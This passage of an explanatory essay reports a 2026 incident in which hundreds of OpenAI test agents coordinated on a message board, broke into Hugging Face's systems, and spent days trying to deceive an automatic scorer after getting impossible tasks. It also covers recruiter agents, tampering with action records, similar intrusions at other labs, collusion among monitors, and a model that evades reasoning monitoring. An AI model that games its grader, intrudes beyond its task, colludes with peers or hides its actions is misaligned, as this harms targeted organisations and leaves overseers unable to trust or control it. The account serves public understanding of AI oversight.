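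OpenAI let outsiders examine what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They combined login credentials that people had left exposed online with flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production system between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private collections of code.

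ExploitGym's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw the agents had to use did not let anyone break in. Agents with such tasks began looking for a way to cheat. According to early reports, including one from Fortune (2026), they attacked Hugging Face to find the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

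Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and their attack on a real company was part of that effort. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags at once.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% still soon joined in. They reasoned that the research would be useful to everyone on the board, and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

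OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note for others: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the end of May agents had reached the internet without permission, and one internal team had noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board, but the people on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down a shared system, OpenAI took it offline, then resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as to notice.

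OpenAI found the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI had for years published tests of what its models could do if they tried to escape. This time the test gave the models an opportunity to escape, and the people responsible took more than a week to find out.

The outside investigation also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that often made mistakes. OpenAI chose the period they could study. It could also remove confidential information, though the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They weren't asked to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances,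 the question that matters most to anyone who fears a catastrophe.

### How close it came to the scenarios

The incident follows the same logic as Musk's story. People gave a system a number to increase, and it broke into another organization's computers, unasked, because doing so might help. The harm was much smaller. Nobody died, no essential service stopped, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. But the attack answers one objection to the simulations, because the target was a real company with its own security staff.

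It looks much less like self-replication:

| Condition | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Money | The agents didn't need any, because OpenAI was paying for their computing |
| Computers | They ran code on machines at Hugging Face and on a server that another company's customer had rented |
| Copies | OpenAI launched the agents itself, and neither investigation reported that any had taken a model's weights |
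| Survival | Many of the agents stopped when their test runs ended on 12 July |

The agents did not try very hard to survive, either. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. "Recruiter" agents looked for others with little time left and pressed them to take part. Omohundro had predicted that a machine with a goal would protect itself so that it could achieve the goal. These agents behaved more as if the goal belonged to the group and each agent was expendable.

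OpenAI first tried to stop the behavior by closing the original message board in early July, but it had already trained its research model during the weeks when agents were using the board. When testing resumed, agents running on that model built a new board within about a day. Deleting an agent does not remove a behavior that the model learned in training, so every new agent may start with it.

The incident also involved hundreds of cooperating agents, whereas most of the founders' stories involve one brilliant machine. Together the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues thought even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone. Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky that power comes from sharing knowledge widely, and the message board supports him on that point. But all the agents ran inside one lab, on models from one company, so the incident provides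 little evidence about whether a single lab's AI could outgrow the rest of the world.

It also bears on Boaz Barak's hope that developers can use one model to monitor another without the two colluding. Agents that readily help their peers cheat seem unlikely to be reliable monitors. OpenAI maintains that the automatic checks in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If that is right, it would support Barak. A monitor that has a separate job and never sees the message board may be less likely to collude.

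The test's design may partly explain this behaviour, since OpenAI had removed safeguards and given its agents impossible tasks, but other tests led to similar behaviour. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the AI Security Institute had reviewed 122 test runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the task, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Those tests were also permissive, with internet access and no filters against cyber misuse, and the other 112 runs contained no such actions.

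One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which reposted the piece, a reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information happened to be useful. This explanation is probably right, but it isn't comforting, because Musk's imaginary AI also started its war by trying very hard to complete its task.

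OpenAI promised tighter limits on its agents' access to networks, changes to training, a faster response to incidents and more monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work. Such monitoring would probably have exposed this attack early, because the agents tampered with records of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning. Later models may be harder to monitor this way, since Gemini 4 Argon can already often evade it.
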